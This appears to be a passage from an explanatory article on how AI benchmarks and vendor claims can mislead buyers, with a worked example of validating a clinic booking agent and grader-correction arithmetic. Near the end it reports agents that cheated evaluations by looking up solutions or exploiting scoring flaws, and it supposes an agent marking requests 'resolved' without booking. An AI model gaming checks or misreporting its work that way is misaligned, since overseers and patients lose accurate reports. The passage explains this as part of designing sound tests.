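With the adapter, the effort setting has little effect on the score. Without the adapter, the score ranges from 17.5% to 62.7%, and low effort does worse than none. Someone who saw only the right-hand column might ignore the effort setting, which would be a serious mistake if their own software discarded the model's reasoning between steps. In these runs, maximum effort was also the cheapest setting both with and without the adapter.

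OpenAI and ARC Prize had already argued over which set-up to use when testing an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 7.8% in the official set-up, and that OpenAI then published a much better result from its own. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the technical set-up as well as the model. ARC Prize replied that a fair comparison needs the same conditions for everyone. Both are right, and ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result. The standard result is better for comparing developers' models under equal conditions, but a buyer should give more weight to the result from whichever set-up is closer to the product they will use.

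Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on the Intelligence Index at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, but Artificial Analysis found that maximum effort costs about ten times as much per task. If a vendor quotes the higher score but runs its product at low effort to save money, the buyer gets much weaker performance than advertised.

### A high rank and a lot of guessing

GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second on the Intelligence Index when it came out and had a "hallucination rate" of 59% at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). This rate is not the percentage of its answers that were false.

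The test asks short factual questions on subjects such as law, health and engineering. The model can't search the web, and its instructions are to answer only if it is confident. Another AI model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define the rate as:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

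The formula leaves out correct answers, so the 59% means that when GPT-6.2 Astra didn't answer fully correctly, it gave a wrong answer 59% of the time. The rest of those times, it was partly right or declined to answer.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives enough figures to calculate how three other models did on every 100 questions. The count for Claude Opus 5.5 comes from its test score, the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect.

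| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Partly correct or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

Claude Opus 5.5 gave the most correct answers of these three but also more than three times as many wrong answers as Carbon. A researcher who checks every answer might prefer Claude. A pharmacist's assistant that gives doses from memory should probably use one of the Gemini models, or none of them, since even two wrong doses in 100 could be too many.

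The overall ranking barely reflects this difference, because avoiding wrong guesses counts for only 5% of the index. If a model's hallucination rate fell from 59% to 11% and nothing else changed, its overall score would rise by 2.4 points.

The rate has its own weakness, because a model that never answered anything would score a perfect 0%. Models also answer the test questions without documents or a search tool. A model that guesses freely under these conditions may do better when it has a patient's record, but measuring how much better requires a test with records.

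### Contamination and private tests

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or answers are in a model's training data. The model may then recall an answer instead of working it out. Popular benchmarks are especially likely to be contaminated because people discuss the questions online.

The usual defence is to keep the questions secret. About 60% of the Intelligence Index now comes from tests with private questions or held-out answers. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the organisers report leading scores only on semi-private and private sets of puzzles. But testers usually have to send their questions to the developer's servers to run a model, so they can often keep the questions only semi-private.

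Keeping test questions secret also doesn't stop a developer from training on similar tasks. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in 2025, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's numbering of colours, although the test didn't include it. This suggests that earlier ARC puzzles were well represented in the model's training data, even if it had never seen the secret ones. Its score might still be good evidence of its ability to solve new ARC puzzles, but would be weaker evidence of its ability to solve unfamiliar problems in general.

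Another drawback of private questions is that fewer people can find mistakes in them. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that is almost entirely private. According to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch AI had addressed errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 and removed 12.

Testers can avoid leaked answers by using problems that nobody has solved. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 mathematical problems that were unsolved in August 2026 and gave five AI models a budget of $300 per problem. The models had to write proofs that a computer could check. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the others solved none.

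AI has solved several problems more famous than these, and newer models or larger budgets may well do better. But this test has the advantage of counting failures. Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator", since developers often don't disclose how many problems a model attempted, what it cost or how much people helped. Buyers should be equally wary of vendors' demonstrations. If a vendor shows five perfect bookings by its agent, the buyer should ask how many attempts it recorded in total.

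### Choosing which result to publish

Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues found that a few large developers could test many private versions of a model there and publish only the one they preferred. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the period before it released Llama 4.

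Reporting only the best score from several versions of a model can inflate the result even if all the versions are equally good. If chance alone gives each score a standard error of ten points, the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 20 points above its true level on average. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model and received scores 17 points apart.

The researchers also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with open weights together received about 30%. A developer with more of the visitors' questions can train its models to do better on similar questions.

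LMArena disputed some of the figures and denied treating anyone unfairly. It said that its pre-release testing policy was public, that any developer could submit models, and that visitors kept voting on a model after its release. New votes address the problem of luck well, provided that they replace or outnumber the earlier ones. They don't help if a developer has picked the version that best suits the site's visitors, who may like long, friendly answers more than a nurse would.

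The released model must also be the one that received the score. Meta advertised the second-place LMArena ranking of an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, but the downloadable version later ranked 32nd. Meta said it experiments with many custom variants and denied having trained its models on test sets. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version had been customised to appeal to voters, and it tightened its rules. The clinics should check the version in their contract and ask a vendor how many other versions it tested.

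### The FrontierMath dispute

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI disclosed only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms the following month. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems. It owned them and had their solutions, except for 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising, for which OpenAI would receive only the questions. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the funding. Epoch AI conceded that it should have been more open with contributors.

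Epoch AI's staff said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and an OpenAI employee said the company hadn't used them to guide o3's development at all. In *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one critic called the arrangement "an incredibly obvious conflict of interest", and another argued that breaking a written promise would at least expose OpenAI to more legal risk.

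Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. But a company that has the answers can use them to decide which of its models or settings to announce, even if it doesn't train on the problems. In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 and got about 10%. OpenAI had used more computing power, an earlier version of the model and a different selection of problems in its own test, so the gap between the results doesn't prove anything improper. But outsiders couldn't tell how much of the gap each difference explained.

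Epoch AI has since disclosed its relationship with OpenAI much more clearly, and FrontierMath's page states that OpenAI has exclusive access to some of the problems. OpenAI paid for a further audit of the benchmark's data in 2026. Hard problems are expensive to write, and AI companies have the money and the interest to fund them. If a developer pays for a test, someone else should hold a substantial set of the answers from the start, and the arrangement should be public before the first score is released.

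### Testing an application on real tasks

Buyers can avoid many of these problems by testing the finished application on their own work. Suppose the clinics' vendor now offers an agent that handles routine requests. It finds the patient's record, books an appointment and drafts a reply for a nurse to approve.

The validator draws 2,000 routine requests at random from the clinics' past messages. The agent works in a copy of the booking system so that it can't move anyone's real appointment. The validator doesn't remove requests that the agent should pass to a nurse, such as a question about changing a dose, because recognising them is part of the agent's job.

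The validator then needs rules for scoring the drafts. A good set of rules would accept a reply if it answers the patient's question, gives the right time and place, and offers no medical advice. "Helpful and accurate" is too vague, since two nurses could apply it differently. Some mistakes, such as naming another patient, should fail a reply however good the rest is. Two nurses try the rules separately on 50 practice drafts, compare their scores and rewrite any rule they read differently.

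The validator should time the nurses' work, even though asking them whether the agent saves time would be easier, because their impression could be wrong. METR's *Why donate?* describes a randomised trial in which experienced programmers believed that AI tools from early 2025 had made them about 20% faster, when they had taken 19% longer. Today's tools are much better, but users may still misjudge the benefit.

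### Correcting an AI grader

A nurse would need about 67 hours to score 2,000 drafts at two minutes each. An AI grader can do it in minutes, but its mistakes don't necessarily cancel out. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. GPT-4 also tended to favour longer answers, and its choice could depend on which answer came first.

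A validator should therefore check the grader against people. Jackson and colleagues did this when they compared several models with human grading and chose the one that agreed best. The clinics' validator can go further and correct the final figure. Nurses score a random 400 of the 2,000 drafts without seeing the AI's grades:

| | Nurses accept | Nurses reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI grader passes | 304 | 32 | 336 |
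| AI grader fails | 16 | 48 | 64 |
| Total | 320 | 80 | 400 |

The grader agreed with the nurses on 352 of 400 draft replies (88%), but it passed 32 of the 80 that the nurses rejected (40%).

Across all 2,000 drafts, the grader passed 1,700, or 85%. To correct this, the validator uses the rows of the table. The nurses accepted 304 of the 336 drafts that the grader passed (about 90%) and 16 of the 64 that it failed (25%). Applied to the full set, this gives:

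1,700 × 304/336 + 300 × 16/64 ≈ 1,538 + 75 = 1,613

The corrected share of acceptable replies is 1,613 out of 2,000, or about 81%, with a 95% interval of about 77% to 84%. If the clinics required 85%, the uncorrected score would just meet the requirement, but the corrected score would fall short even at the top of its interval.

The nurses' 400 labels alone would have given an estimate of 80%, with an interval of about 76% to 84%. Adding the AI's grades narrowed the interval only slightly, about as much as another 160 nurse labels would have. A more accurate grader would have helped more, but one that misses 40% of bad replies can't replace many nurse labels, no matter how many drafts it grades.

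The correction also may not work for the next version of the agent. Suppose the grader passes 90% of the new version's drafts. With the same row percentages as before, the corrected figure would be 84%. The validator could instead assume that the grader still passes 95% of good drafts and 40% of bad ones, as it did in the columns of the table:

(0.90 − 0.40) ÷ (0.95 − 0.40) ≈ 0.91

The two methods disagree by seven percentage points because they assume different things have stayed the same. The new version may make mistakes that the grader is better or worse at spotting, so neither assumption is safe, and the nurses should label a fresh sample.

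### Scoring an agent's steps and its whole task

To handle a request, the clinics' agent has to understand it, find the record, choose the right kind of appointment, book it and write the reply. If each of these five steps independently succeeds 97% of the time, the agent completes the whole task about 86% of the time (0.97⁵). A vendor could truthfully advertise a 97% success rate per step even though the agent fails on about one request in seven.

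The main score should therefore measure success on the whole task. Several benchmarks in the Intelligence Index work this way. Terminal-Bench-Science counts a task as passed only if every one of its tests passes, and FrontierCode gives zero to a code change that fails any essential check. In AutomationBench-AA, an agent that completes the task but violates a guardrail gets no credit. The clinics need the same rule, because an agent might book the right appointment after opening the wrong patient's record.

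Step scores are still useful for finding faults. If most failed tasks go wrong at the booking step, the vendor may only need to fix the connection to the calendar. But the validator shouldn't mark a task as failed just because the agent took an unexpected route or corrected its own harmless mistake.

An agent may also succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so the validator should run each task several times. Suppose two agents each complete 90% of requests on average. One always completes the same 90% and fails at the rest. The other has a 90% chance of completing any request, so it would complete only 59% of them five times in a row. The clinics should prefer the first agent if they can identify the requests it can't handle and send those to a nurse, which they can't do with the second agent because its failures are unpredictable.

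Reading a sample of the agent's logs is worthwhile even when the scores are good. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (2025), the US standards agency NIST described agents that looked up solutions online or exploited flaws in the scoring. The clinics' agent might pass a booking test by marking a request "resolved" without booking anything if the scoring software checked only that label, so the software should check the calendar.

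### Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot

Singapore tried this kind of testing on real products in 2025. Its media and technology regulator, IMDA, and the AI Verify Foundation, which IMDA set up, matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Participants included Changi General Hospital and the bank Standard Chartered. The tests covered whole applications in their own settings rather than the underlying models.

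The foundation's report on the pilot drew four main lessons:

- The setting determines which risks are worth testing. Participants had to work out what could go wrong in their own application before they could choose a test.
- Hardly anyone had suitable test data ready. Testers often had to create realistic cases, with help from people who knew the work.
- Testing only the final output may not be enough. Checks at points inside the application can show where an error began.
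- AI graders are necessary for testing on a large scale, but they need careful design and checks against human judgement.

All but the first of these lessons would apply to almost any validation of a language model, and they fit the clinics' experience. The pilot is good evidence that outside firms can test such products, and of where they have difficulty doing so. It had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the tested applications went on to work better than untested ones. The organisations also volunteered, and a company that suspected its product was bad would have had less reason to join.

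IMDA and the foundation followed the pilot with a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which also covers agents. They used what they learned in a draft starter kit for testing applications built on language models. For banks in countries whose guidance leaves out generative AI, practical advice like this may be more useful than another set of principles.

### NIST's work on benchmarks and statistics

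In January 2026, NIST in the United States published draft advice called *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. It covers deciding what to measure, choosing and running a benchmark, and analysing and reporting the results. A tester who follows it would record most of the details that caused the disputes over ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath, such as the settings and the software around the model. It deals with automated tests, so the clinics can't use it to find out how nurses will behave once they have the agent.

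The following month, NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguished two quantities that people often confuse: a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark, and its accuracy on the wider range of questions the benchmark represents.

This is why running the clinics' messages several times doesn't count as a larger sample. Extra runs give a more precise result for those messages, but only new messages can narrow the interval for messages patients will send next year.

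NIST also shows how a statistical model can estimate each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability together. This can give more precise results from the same data. It can also reveal odd questions, such as one that strong AI models miss and weak ones get right, which may have a wrong answer in the key. The extra precision depends on assumptions about how difficulty and ability combine, which testers have to check. Even then, the results apply only to questions like those in the benchmark. If those questions came from a city hospital's patients, a statistical model can't make them representative of the clinics' patients.
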